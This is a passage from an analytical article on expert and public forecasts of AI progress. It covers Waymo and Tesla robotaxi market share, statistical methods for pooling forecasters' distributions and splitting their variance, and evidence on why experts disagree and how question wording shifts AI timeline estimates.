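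The panelist held the market at 13.6 million trips a day for simplicity. If it grew by 15% a year from 2024, it would reach about 31 million trips a day in 2030, and the forecast share would fall from 18% to 8%. But if the organizers' total was too high and the market was 7 million trips a day in 2026, it would grow to only about 12 million by 2030 at the same rate. The two simplifications would then roughly cancel out, leaving the share near 18%.

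### Why ratios suit this question better than points

Because growth compounds, small differences in expected growth rates lead to large differences in percentage points. The middle half of the experts' forecasts for 2030 ranges from 10% to 40% of trips. Starting from the April 2025 share, the two ends of that range correspond to growth of 1.9-fold and 2.4-fold a year, so everyone within it could agree that robotaxi use will roughly double annually.

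The experts' median is 20%, with quartiles of 10% and 40%. Each quartile differs from the median by a factor of two, although the upper one is twice as far away in percentage points. The public's range for 2030 is just as even in ratio terms, with 5% and 29% each differing from 12% by a factor of about 2.4. This is what one would expect if panelists thought in terms of doublings.

The choice of scale also affects which group seems most divided. For 2030, the experts have the widest range in percentage points, at 30 compared with 22 for the superforecasters. But the superforecasters' upper quartile is more than eight times their lower quartile, while the experts' is four times theirs. Ratios stop being useful at high shares, since 40% can't triple, so it is better to compare odds there. The odds are the number of self-driving trips per trip with a human driver, which has no upper limit.

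### The arguments, and what has happened to them

Panelists with high forecasts stressed that Waymo already carries paying passengers and has far fewer crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags than human drivers do. They also expected a feedback loop in which more cars collect more data, which makes the cars safer and easier to deploy. Panelists with low forecasts pointed to the long history of missed promises about self-driving cars. One argued that Waymo has to adapt its system to each region, sometimes down to individual intersections, so growth would be closer to linear than exponential.

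The evidence since then is mixed. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters of 2026, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The regulator counts any contact as a collision, however minor. But Waymo's fleet has grown roughly linearly, which means its percentage growth rate has been falling. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), by a former Waymo engineer at a forecasting company, notes that Waymo had been adding 265 to 300 vehicles a month.

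Regulation has both helped and hindered driverless ride-hailing. Some panelists thought that the Trump administration's dislike of rules would speed adoption, while others expected a patchwork of state rules to deter investors. In August 2026 California approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, but on November 11 its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and that the department called Waymo's freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market.

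In an earlier pause, Waymo stopped freeway rides from May to late July, and its trips in California fell from 47,205 a day in April to 44,964 in June. Hubbard finds that they dropped further in July and August and then rose by about 24% in September. The freeway pause may not explain all of these changes. If a forecast assumes yearly doubling, one flat year halves the final share, which would cut Mayland's 17.3% for 2030 to 8.6%.

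Weather was another objection, because Waymo had started in places with little snow or ice. It has since opened in Denver, which gets a lot of both, but water has caused more trouble so far. In May 2026 the company halted service in five cities because its cars kept driving into floods, and in November storms stopped its service in the San Francisco Bay Area for about two days.

The cost of robotaxis is still disputed. One panelist with a low forecast noted that Waymo's rides were 30% to 40% more expensive than Uber's and Lyft's, and others cited the cost of buying and supervising the vehicles. FutureSearch estimates that each of Waymo's older Jaguars costs $150,000 to $200,000 with its equipment. Waymo's new model, the Ojai, needs 42% fewer sensors and starts from a Chinese-built vehicle that costs about $32,000. That price excludes the sensors and computers, but the Ojai should still be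 much cheaper than the Jaguar. FutureSearch sees a 33% chance that the US government will restrict imports of the Ojai by mid-2027. Stephanie Brinley, an automotive analyst quoted in Observer's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Ramps Up Robotaxi Deals as Freight Revenue Jumps* (2026), thinks operators have yet to prove that a robotaxi costs less than paying a driver.

Panelists disagreed most about Tesla. Optimists thought it could turn cars it already mass-produces into robotaxis. A skeptic put the chance that all of Tesla's new cars would leave the factory ready to work as robotaxis at well under 25%. By November 17, 2026, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though registered vehicles aren't necessarily carrying riders.

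### The share in late 2026

Waymo's public ridership figure has hardly changed since March 2026, when InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported 500,000 paid rides a week. In mid-November the company still gave the figure as "over half a million". Other evidence suggests that ridership has grown since the spring. In a separate forecast, FutureSearch (2026) estimates 550,000 to 700,000 paid rides a week, noting that weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, that recall filings list 4,488 vehicles, and that Waymo now serves 15 cities.

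However, miles are a weak guide to rides. Hubbard reports that in California, nearly 48% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41% in the second. Rides fell by 3% while miles rose by 18%. The state's total in September was 1,528,823 rides, about 357,000 a week, so the low end of FutureSearch's range would require almost 200,000 a week in the rest of the country.

Tesla's rides are harder to count. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports the company's latest milestone, from December 2, but Tesla has not said whether those miles include trips with a human supervisor. In September, Tesla announced one million unsupervised miles, and TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the pace at roughly 148,000 a week. If every one of those miles had carried a passenger, and trips were as long as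 Waymo's in California (4.25 miles on average), Tesla would have provided about 5,000 Level 4 rides a day. The number of vehicles on its Texas register has grown about 3.6-fold since then. If rides grew in proportion, Tesla could provide about 18,000 a day, or about 9,000 if half the miles are empty, as they are for Waymo.

Smaller operators add a little more. Amazon's Zoox had 25% of the users of the three leading robotaxi apps in June 2026, compared with Waymo's 69%, according to the app-data company Apptopia (2026). These figures count users rather than rides, so someone who tries Zoox once in a month counts as much as a daily Waymo customer. Hyundai's Motional offers rides through Uber in Las Vegas. Uber (2026) expects about 700 fully driverless vehicles on its app by the end of the year, presumably including Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta.

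About 100,000 Level 4 rides a day is therefore a reasonable working figure, with Waymo providing about nine-tenths of them. That is 0.7% of the organizers' figure of 13.6 million trips a day for the whole market, or 1.4% of a market of 7 million, which fits Uber's own numbers better. The share is well above the national level in California, where Waymo's September rides amount to between 5% and 6% of all trips if Uber and Lyft still provide about as many as Donnelly reported.

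The panelist's extrapolation has held up well, partly by luck. It implied 3,500 cars and 588,000 rides a week at the end of 2026. Waymo has about 1,000 more cars than that, but each gives about 20 rides a day instead of 24, so the number of rides is close to the prediction. In February, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, expected more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). FutureSearch now expects the next official figure to be about 650,000 and gives a million less than a 10% chance.

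### The growth the forecasts now need

This table shows how fast the share would have to grow from the end of 2026 to match each group's median. The first number in each cell uses the organizers' market size of 13.6 million trips a day, and the second uses 7 million.

| Group | Growth needed during 2027 | Growth needed per year to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (7%, then 20%) | 9.5-fold or 4.9-fold | 2.3-fold or 1.9-fold |
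| Superforecasters (2%, then 8%) | 2.7-fold or 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold or 1.5-fold |
| Public (5%, then 12%) | 6.8-fold or 3.5-fold | 2.0-fold or 1.7-fold |

These are growth rates for the share, so if the whole market grows by 15% a year, the number of robotaxi rides has to grow by a further 15% a year to match them. Waymo's rides have grown 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year since April 2025, and more slowly since March 2026. In California, September's total was 50% higher than a year earlier.

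The experts' median forecast of a 7% share in 2027 is almost certainly too high. In a market of 13.6 million trips a day, that share is 952,000 rides, which would take about 48,000 cars at 20 rides each. With the smaller market, after allowing for growth, it would still take about 28,000. Waymo would have about 8,400 cars at the end of 2027 if it kept adding 300 a month, and Uber expects just over 2,000 driverless vehicles of all makes on its app that year. Only Tesla could conceivably supply the remaining cars, and most of its robotaxis would have to carry passengers without supervision.

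The superforecasters' 2% could prove right, depending largely on the total number of trips. Waymo's 8,400 cars would give 168,000 rides a day, which is 1.2% of 13.6 million trips but 2.1% of the 8 million that the smaller market would reach by then.

The experts' median forecast of 20% for 2030 could still prove right. It would require four years of growth somewhat faster than Waymo's recent pace and a fleet of well over 100,000 cars. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2025 that 35,000 robotaxis would take about 8% of the US market in 2030, and in April 2026 it raised its estimate of 2030 robotaxi revenue from $7 billion to $19 billion. Waymo has ordered 50,000 cars from Hyundai for delivery over several years, which would be enough for a large part of the superforecasters' 8% but less than half of what the experts' median requires.

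## How the spread of a panel's answers is measured

At least three different ranges can go with the median expert's forecast of 20% for the self-driving share of ride-hailing trips in 2030, depending on how an analyst summarizes the panel's answers. Murphy and colleagues report all three for each group:

| Group | Middle half of the central forecasts | Median panelist's own range | Middle half of the pooled distribution |
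|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10% to 40% | 8% to 35% | 6.9% to 46.2% |
| Superforecasters | 3% to 25% | 4% to 20% | 3% to 25% |
| Public | 5% to 29% | 5% to 20% | 4% to 31% |

The range covering the middle half of the experts' central forecasts uses one number from each person and leaves out how sure that person is. A range of 10% to 40% would be the same whether every expert was nearly certain of their forecast or had almost no idea.

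The median panelist's own range doesn't measure how far apart the panelists' forecasts are. It gives only a rough idea of how unsure a typical panelist is, because its two ends can come from different people. In the earlier example of five invented forecasters, it runs from 12% to 26%, a width of 14 points, but the median width of the five individual ranges is 11 points. Murphy and colleagues plan to report the widths of individual ranges in later work.

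The pooled distribution combines disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty. If you repeatedly picked an expert at random and drew one outcome according to that expert's probabilities, half of the draws would fall between 6.9% and 46.2%.

The spread of experts' central forecasts can differ a lot from the range an individual expert gives. For the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 27.3% to 37.5%, while the median expert's own range was much wider, from 23.3% to 41.3%. The actual score, 40.7%, was outside the first range and just inside the second.

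### Why none of them is a confidence interval

A confidence interval, in the strict sense, shows how much an estimate might change if researchers had surveyed different people. Murphy and colleagues report that experts' answers about the rapid scenario averaged 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.1% to 23.7%. The middle half of the individual answers ranged much more widely, from 10% to 30%. The average is precise because the panel has several hundred members, but that precision is not evidence that the average is right.

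*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the large 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers and found that the 95% confidence interval for the average forecast was far narrower than the range of the forecasts themselves. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the whole chart, so Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half instead. The middle half of the researchers put the chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

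People also use "confidence interval" loosely, for a range that should contain the true outcome a stated share of the time. The three ranges in the table aren't guaranteed to do this either. The range from 10% to 40% comes from counting experts, and if most of them share a mistake, the outcome can easily fall outside it. The median expert's own range would contain about half of all outcomes only if experts judged their own uncertainty well. The pooled range has a different problem, even when every expert is a good judge.

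### How to build a pooled distribution

Each panelist gives only three numbers, the 25%, 50% and 75% values, so the organizers first use a computer to fit a curve that gives a full distribution. For quantities with both a floor and a ceiling, such as a percentage, they use a beta curve, which can peak in the middle, lean to one side or be concentrated near either end. For quantities with a limit on only one side, such as dollars of investment, they use a gamma curve, which for a quantity that can't be negative starts at zero and has a long tail of high values. Each type of curve has two numbers that control its shape. The computer adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between the curve's 25%, 50% and 75% values and the panelist's.

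The organizers then average the experts' curves. Each curve gives a probability that the outcome will fall below a given threshold, such as 10% of trips. The pooled probability for that threshold is the average of these probabilities, using the same weights that correct for who answered the survey. Repeating this for every threshold gives the pooled distribution. Its 25th percentile is the threshold at which the pooled probability reaches 25%, which the organizers find by drawing random outcomes from the pooled distribution.

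In an invented example, one forecaster thinks the self-driving share will be between 5% and 15%, with every value in that range equally likely, and another thinks the same about 35% to 45%. In the pooled distribution, half of the probability lies in each range and none in between. Its 25th percentile is 10%, because the two forecasters put the chance of a share below 10% at 50% and 0%, which average to 25%. Its 75th percentile is 40%.

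An analyst could average the forecasters' values at each percentile instead of averaging their probabilities. The two 25th percentiles are 7.5% and 37.5%, which average 22.5%, and the two 75th percentiles average 27.5%. The combined forecast would then place the share between 20% and 30% with certainty, although both forecasters consider a share in that range impossible. Krüger (2024) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that averaging values gives a less uncertain distribution than averaging probabilities, by the most common measures of uncertainty.

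The median expert's own range runs from the median of the experts' 25% values to the median of their 75% values, a method similar to averaging values. This helps explain why the range, 8% to 35%, is narrower than the pooled range of 6.9% to 46.2%. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the AI Impacts data, where combining forecasts by their median always gave a more concentrated distribution than averaging the probabilities.

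Pooling the experts' distributions can also shift the median. The median expert predicted that 1.6% of new drug sales in 2027 will come from AI-discovered drugs, but the median of the pooled distribution is 2.5%. The share starts near zero, so nearly all the uncertainty is on the high side, and pooling includes the high values that each expert considered possible but unlikely.

### The part of the curve that nobody forecast

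Half of each panelist's probability lies outside the range covered by their three answers. The fitted curve estimates that half from the shape of the middle half, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable outside the range.

The missing half of the distribution can greatly affect the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose one person's three answers on the ride-hailing question are 8%, 20% and 35%, and that all values within each quarter of the distribution are equally likely. The lowest quarter runs from 0% to 8%, but we can't tell from the answers where the highest quarter ends. The standard deviation is about 15 points if that quarter ends at 50% and about 26 points if it ends at 100%.

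The curves don't always fit the middle either, because a beta or gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and generally can't pass exactly through three points. Adamczewski shows how poor the fit can be in earlier analyses of the AI Impacts surveys, which used gamma curves. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. Those analyses minimized errors in probability, whereas LEAP minimizes errors in the values, so LEAP's poor fits will look different. Under LEAP's method, missing a 25% value of 3 by two points counts the same as missing a 75% value of 35 by two points, even though the first error is much larger in proportion.

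When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. Taking the median of the probabilities instead of their average changed it much more. The first result suggests that the choice of curve matters little for the middle percentiles of a pooled distribution, which LEAP's pooled ranges report. It is weaker evidence about the variance, which depends heavily on the tails.

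### Splitting the spread in two

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, or the square of the standard deviation. Analysts use it to separate individual uncertainty from disagreement in a pooled distribution because the two parts add up exactly to the total, a rule known as the law of total variance.

Choose forecaster *i* at random and draw an outcome *y* from that person's distribution. Let *m*ᵢ be the forecaster's mean, *v*ᵢ the forecaster's variance and *m* the average of all the forecasters' means. The distance from the outcome to the panel's mean has two parts:

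*y* − *m* = (*y* − *m*ᵢ) + (*m*ᵢ − *m*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*y* − *m*)² = (*y* − *m*ᵢ)² + (*m*ᵢ − *m*)² + 2(*y* − *m*ᵢ)(*m*ᵢ − *m*)

Now average over many draws from the same forecaster. The average of (*y* − *m*ᵢ)² is the forecaster's own variance, *v*ᵢ. The last term averages zero, because the draws fall above and below *m*ᵢ in a way that cancels out. Averaging what remains over all the forecasters gives

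total variance = average of *v*ᵢ + average of (*m*ᵢ − *m*)²

The average of the forecasters' own variances is individual uncertainty, and the variance of their means is disagreement. Here is the calculation for three invented forecasters of the ride-hailing share, in percentage points:

| Forecaster | Mean | Standard deviation | Own variance | Squared distance from the panel's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
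| A | 8 | 12 | 144 | 144 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 144 | 0 |
| C | 32 | 12 | 144 | 144 |
| Average | 20 | | 144 | 96 |

The total variance is 144 + 96 = 240, so individual uncertainty accounts for 60% of it and disagreement for 40%. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 240, or about 15.5 points. Standard deviations can't be added the way variances can. Adding the 12 points for individual uncertainty to the 9.8 for disagreement would give 21.8, which is too high.

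Disagreement can also be calculated from pairs of forecasters, without the panel's mean. The squared gaps between the forecasters' means are 144 for A and B, 144 for B and C, and 576 for A and C. Their sum is 864, and dividing it by 9, the square of the number of forecasters, again gives 96. Krüger shows that the split works for measures of uncertainty based on any proper scoring rule, and that the calculation from pairs works for a large family of these rules, including the Brier score.

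The split expresses disagreement and individual uncertainty as shares of the total, so one share can rise only if the other falls. If A, B and C each became more confident and halved their standard deviations to 6 points, individual uncertainty would fall from 144 to 36. Disagreement's share of the total would rise from 40% to 73%, even though the three forecasters disagreed as much as before.

### Yes-or-no events

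For an event that either happens or doesn't, each forecaster gives one probability, *p*ᵢ. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's mean is then *p*ᵢ and the variance is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It is also the Brier loss that an honest forecaster expects. Writing *p* for the average probability,

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of the *p*ᵢ

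Disagreement is the variance of the panel members' probabilities. Total uncertainty, which is individual uncertainty plus disagreement, depends only on the average probability. If every member says 50%, the total is 0.25 and all of it is individual uncertainty. If half say 0% and the other half say 100%, the total is also 0.25, but all of it is disagreement. The average is 50% in both cases, so a report that gives only the average doesn't show whether the members are individually uncertain or split into two certain camps.

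On real questions, individual uncertainty usually makes up most of this sum, because a forecaster's uncertainty is small only when their forecast is close to 0% or 100%. The median expert in LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while a quarter gave 30% or less and a quarter gave at least 81%. Three forecasters who said 30%, 60% and 81% would have an average of 57% and a total variance of 0.245. Individual uncertainty would contribute 0.201 and disagreement only 0.044, or 18%, even though one of them thinks the event unlikely and another very likely.

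### Why a pool of good forecasts is too cautious

The pooled distribution describes what the panel believes. It can still be a poor forecast. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of different probability forecasts is never calibrated when the forecasts themselves are. (A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time.)

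Suppose an event depends on two independent clues, each equally likely to be good or bad. The event has a 90% chance if both clues are good, 50% if only one is, and 10% if both are bad. One forecaster sees only the first clue. If it is good, the second is equally likely to be good or bad, so the right forecast is 70%, halfway between 90% and 50%. If it is bad, the right forecast is 30%. The other forecaster sees only the second clue and reasons the same way, so both are perfectly calibrated.

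| Clues | Forecasts | Average | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 70% and 70% | 70% | 90% |
| One good, one bad | 70% and 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Both bad | 30% and 30% | 30% | 10% |

When the average forecast is 70%, the event happens 90% of the time. The average is too close to 50% because it doesn't account for two people reaching the same conclusion from different evidence.

Krüger calculates the size of this error. If all the forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly on average, the pool's expected loss exceeds its actual loss by twice the average disagreement, measured as the variance of their probabilities. In the example, the two forecasters differ half of the time, and the variance is then 0.04, so the average disagreement is 0.02. The pool's expected Brier loss is 0.23 and its actual loss is 0.19, a gap of 0.04.

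The result also holds for quantities that can take any value, not just yes-or-no events. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof by Hora for such quantities, which include a share of trips. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, explains that the more the individual forecasts differ, the wider the mixture becomes and the more likely it is to be underconfident.

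Averaging the probabilities from calibrated forecasts makes the pooled forecast underconfident, so if LEAP's experts are individually calibrated, the share of trips in 2030 has a better than even chance of falling between 6.9% and 46.2%. If the experts are overconfident, pooling may widen their ranges by about the right amount, or not by enough. Ranjan and Gneiting propose adjusting the averaged probability with a curve fitted to past results, which can move it away from 50%. Fitting that curve takes many resolved questions, which LEAP doesn't have because it started in 2025. Other researchers leave some of the forecasts out of the pool. Averaging values instead of probabilities reduces the underconfidence, but Krüger proves that it doesn't produce a fully calibrated forecast either. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate way to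 combine the answers.

### LEAP's split

Across all the questions in the first three waves that let panelists express uncertainty, individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance in the experts' pooled distributions and disagreement for 51%. Murphy and colleagues also give the split for particular questions:

| Experts' forecast | Year | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
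| Self-driving share of ride-hailing trips | 2027 | 53% | 47% |
| | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | 2027 | 41% | 59% |
| | 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| | 2040 | 48% | 52% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2025 | 65% | 35% |
| | 2030 | 53% | 47% |

For work hours, the pooled standard deviation is 5.7 points for 2025, 13 points for 2027 and 22 points for 2030. Applying the shares to the variances gives separate standard deviations for the uncertainty within each expert's forecast and the disagreement between experts. Between 2025 and 2030, individual uncertainty grows from about 4.6 points to 16, or 3.5-fold, and disagreement grows from about 3.4 points to 15, or 4.5-fold.

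The median expert's forecast for 2030 is 18%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Since the share can't be negative, most of that spread must come from high values. Writing the forecast as "18%, plus or minus 22 points" would therefore be misleading, and the pooled quartiles of 7.3% and 34.6% describe the spread better.

Individual uncertainty accounts for only 37% of the variance in the public's forecasts. This could be because members of the public disagree more than the experts do, because each is surer of their own answer, or both. On the ride-hailing question for 2030, the public's share is lower because individuals are surer. Their central forecasts are less spread out than the experts' in percentage points, but the median member of the public has a range of 15 points, compared with 27 for the median expert. On FrontierMath for 2030, both explanations apply. The middle half of central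 forecasts covers 35 points for the public and 30 for the experts, while the median range is 29 points for the public and 41 for the experts.

### What can shift the shares

When a LEAP question asks for a single estimate, panelists give no range, so the whole spread would count as disagreement, however unsure they were. The organizers leave such questions out of the 49% and 51%. The questions they include can have a milder version of this problem, because their checks allow a panelist to give the same number for all three percentiles. Someone who answers 20%, 20% and 20%, out of haste or because they don't understand percentiles, adds nothing to the measured individual uncertainty.

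Extreme answers have a large effect because variance uses squared distances from the mean. Suppose a fourth forecaster joins A, B and C with a mean of 80 and the same standard deviation of 12. The panel's mean rises from 20 to 35 and disagreement from 96 to 747, which cuts the share of individual uncertainty from 60% to 16%. If the fourth forecaster instead had a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 30, that share would rise to 82%. One person has much less effect in a panel of several hundred, but a tenth of the panel can still account for most of the total variance.

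The organizers limit some of these effects by cleaning the data. They raise any FrontierMath forecast below the baseline of 19% to 19%, because a record can't fall. On the question about jobs, they lower any forecast of growth above 4,000% to 4,000%. Even with that cap, one answer can greatly increase the standard deviation. If 299 experts expected no change and one expected growth of 4,000%, the standard deviation would be about 231 points, while the median and the quartiles would all be zero. The organizers report only central forecasts for the jobs question, so it has no variance split. But a similarly extreme answer could distort the split on any other question without a natural ceiling.

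The work-hours forecast for the end of 2025 shows signs of such an effect. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts was 2.1 points wide, and the median expert's own range was 3.5 points wide. If the central forecasts and each expert's distribution followed bell curves, each standard deviation would be the width of the middle half divided by about 1.35, and combining the two would give a standard deviation of about 3 points. The reported standard deviation is 5.7. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so more than two-thirds of the variance comes from something the quartiles don't show, such as a few very high answers, a few very wide ranges or the long tails of the fitted curves. For 2030, the same calculation gives 21 points, close to the reported 22.

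The assumed tails can also change whether disagreement or individual uncertainty looks larger. The person whose answers were 8%, 20% and 35% had a variance of about 223 if the highest possible share was 50% and about 680 if it was 100%. If everyone on a panel were that unsure and disagreement contributed 400, individual uncertainty would make up 36% of the total with the 50% maximum and 63% with the 100% maximum. The tails may have had this effect on the superforecasters' ride-hailing forecasts for 2030. The variance split attributes 52% to individual uncertainty, even though the middle half of the central forecasts spans 22 points and the median superforecaster's own range spans only 16, which suggests that disagreement is larger. The fitted tails could explain the mismatch, and so could a minority of superforecasters with very wide ranges, because the split averages everyone's variance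 instead of taking the median.

The split also depends on the choice between percentage points and ratios. When distance is measured in points from the median expert's forecast of 20%, a forecast of 60% adds more than five times as much to the sum of squared distances as a forecast of 3%. LEAP's split for ride-hailing therefore mostly reflects the optimists, and a split based on ratios would give the pessimists more influence.

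The shares can vary with the subject and the method. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) applied the law of total variance to forecasts by economists and AI specialists. Individual uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variance for US economic growth in 2030 and about 48% for labor force participation in 2050. The survey asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which leaves only a fifth of each person's probability outside the range, and the researchers fitted bell curves instead of beta or gamma curves. They also dropped many forecasts, presumably because some people's answers for different scenarios were inconsistent. For economic growth in 2030, they dropped 7% of the economists' forecasts, 22% of the AI specialists' and 38% of the public's, so the split describes only the people whose answers the method could use.

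## Why experts give different answers

About half of the variance in LEAP's pooled forecasts comes from experts disagreeing with one another. They may know different things or have different ideas about how AI develops and spreads. They may also read a question differently or answer it carelessly. Researchers hear only from experts who agree to take part. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper, similarly sorts the arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Moral premises shouldn't affect a forecast, though they can affect what a forecaster wants governments to do about it.

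### Does profession explain the differences?

There is only weak evidence in LEAP that experts from different fields forecast differently, even though a computer scientist who builds AI systems and an economist who knows how long factories took to adopt electric motors bring different knowledge to the question. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's four expert communities with each other and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20. The dozen extra results count for little because the comparisons aren't independent. The same people forecast 2027 and 2030, and a group that is optimistic about one year is usually optimistic about the other.

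But the groups are too small for this test to rule out moderate differences. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers in Wave 2. For the share of work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. With that spread, a standard test comparing two groups of 60 would miss a true average difference of four percentage points about seven times in ten, and would detect a difference of eight points about four times in five. LEAP's result is therefore good evidence against large differences between professions, but little evidence against differences of a few points.

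Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of forecasts. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress, although they expected AI to pass the ForecastBench mark sooner. The public differed more from the experts, but their forecasts still overlapped a lot. If you pick an expert and a member of the public at random, the expert is 16% more likely than chance to forecast faster progress, or about 58 times in 100 if chance is 50%.

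The heads of AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, which most of LEAP's panel rejected. Profession doesn't explain this gap, since the panel's industry members gave forecasts much like everyone else's. But few of the industry people invited responded, so the panel may have missed the employees who agree with their chief executives.

### How wording moves the answers

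The best evidence on wording comes from the AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers, which randomly assigned people to different versions of a question. One question was about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents named the years by which they gave this a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. Someone with a consistent view would give the same forecast either way, but the second group's answers tended to imply a later arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, puts the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same.

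Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a much larger effect. These are the years by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close together. They were 69 years apart even in 2023. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the occupation question requiring economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted most of their report, and people directed and checked the work.) That explanation doesn't fit the survey, which told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question about full automation, people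 who got the occupation version had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case could easily lead them to give a later date for full automation.

All these dates are now outdated. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. The experiment still matters for interpreting a panel's forecasts. LEAP's organizers give every panelist the same wording, so a framing effect would move the whole panel earlier or later without widening its spread, and nobody could detect the shift from the answers alone. Wording adds to the spread only when panelists interpret it differently, as they did with the question about AI tutoring.

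Clearer definitions would remove some of the disagreement but probably not most of it. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, though this is their judgment and not a measurement.

Careless answers seem to explain even less, at least among experts. Rounding typically moves a forecast by only a few points. Murphy and colleagues looked for an effect of low effort in the public sample, where they had most reason to suspect one. They compared people who had forecast accurately in the institute's other studies with people who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

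### Growth and jobs under three kinds of progress

The written reasons in LEAP suggest that experts often draw opposite conclusions from the same events. One expert thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called progress over roughly the same period "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. Both had seen the same products, so they presumably differ on how progress works.

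Karger and colleagues designed their study of AI's economic effects to separate respondents' views on how fast AI will improve from their views on what a given improvement would do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less widely cited than those on the full list. Reweighting their responses by experience and continent had little effect on most results, though it noticeably lowered some long-range forecasts of labor force participation.

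Participants first forecast economic growth, labor force participation and other quantities for 2030 and 2050 based on their own beliefs about AI. They then forecast the same quantities under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave each scenario a probability. The scenarios, which resemble those in LEAP's first wave, describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people. The researchers told participants that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

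| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid | Labor force participation, 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

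The probabilities are averages, and the other figures are medians. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

The economists expect AI to improve a lot but the economy to change only a little. Their 2.5% growth forecast is barely above the recent rate of 2.4%, though it is higher than most official and private projections. In writing, they most often explained their forecasts by citing the decades it took for electrification, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

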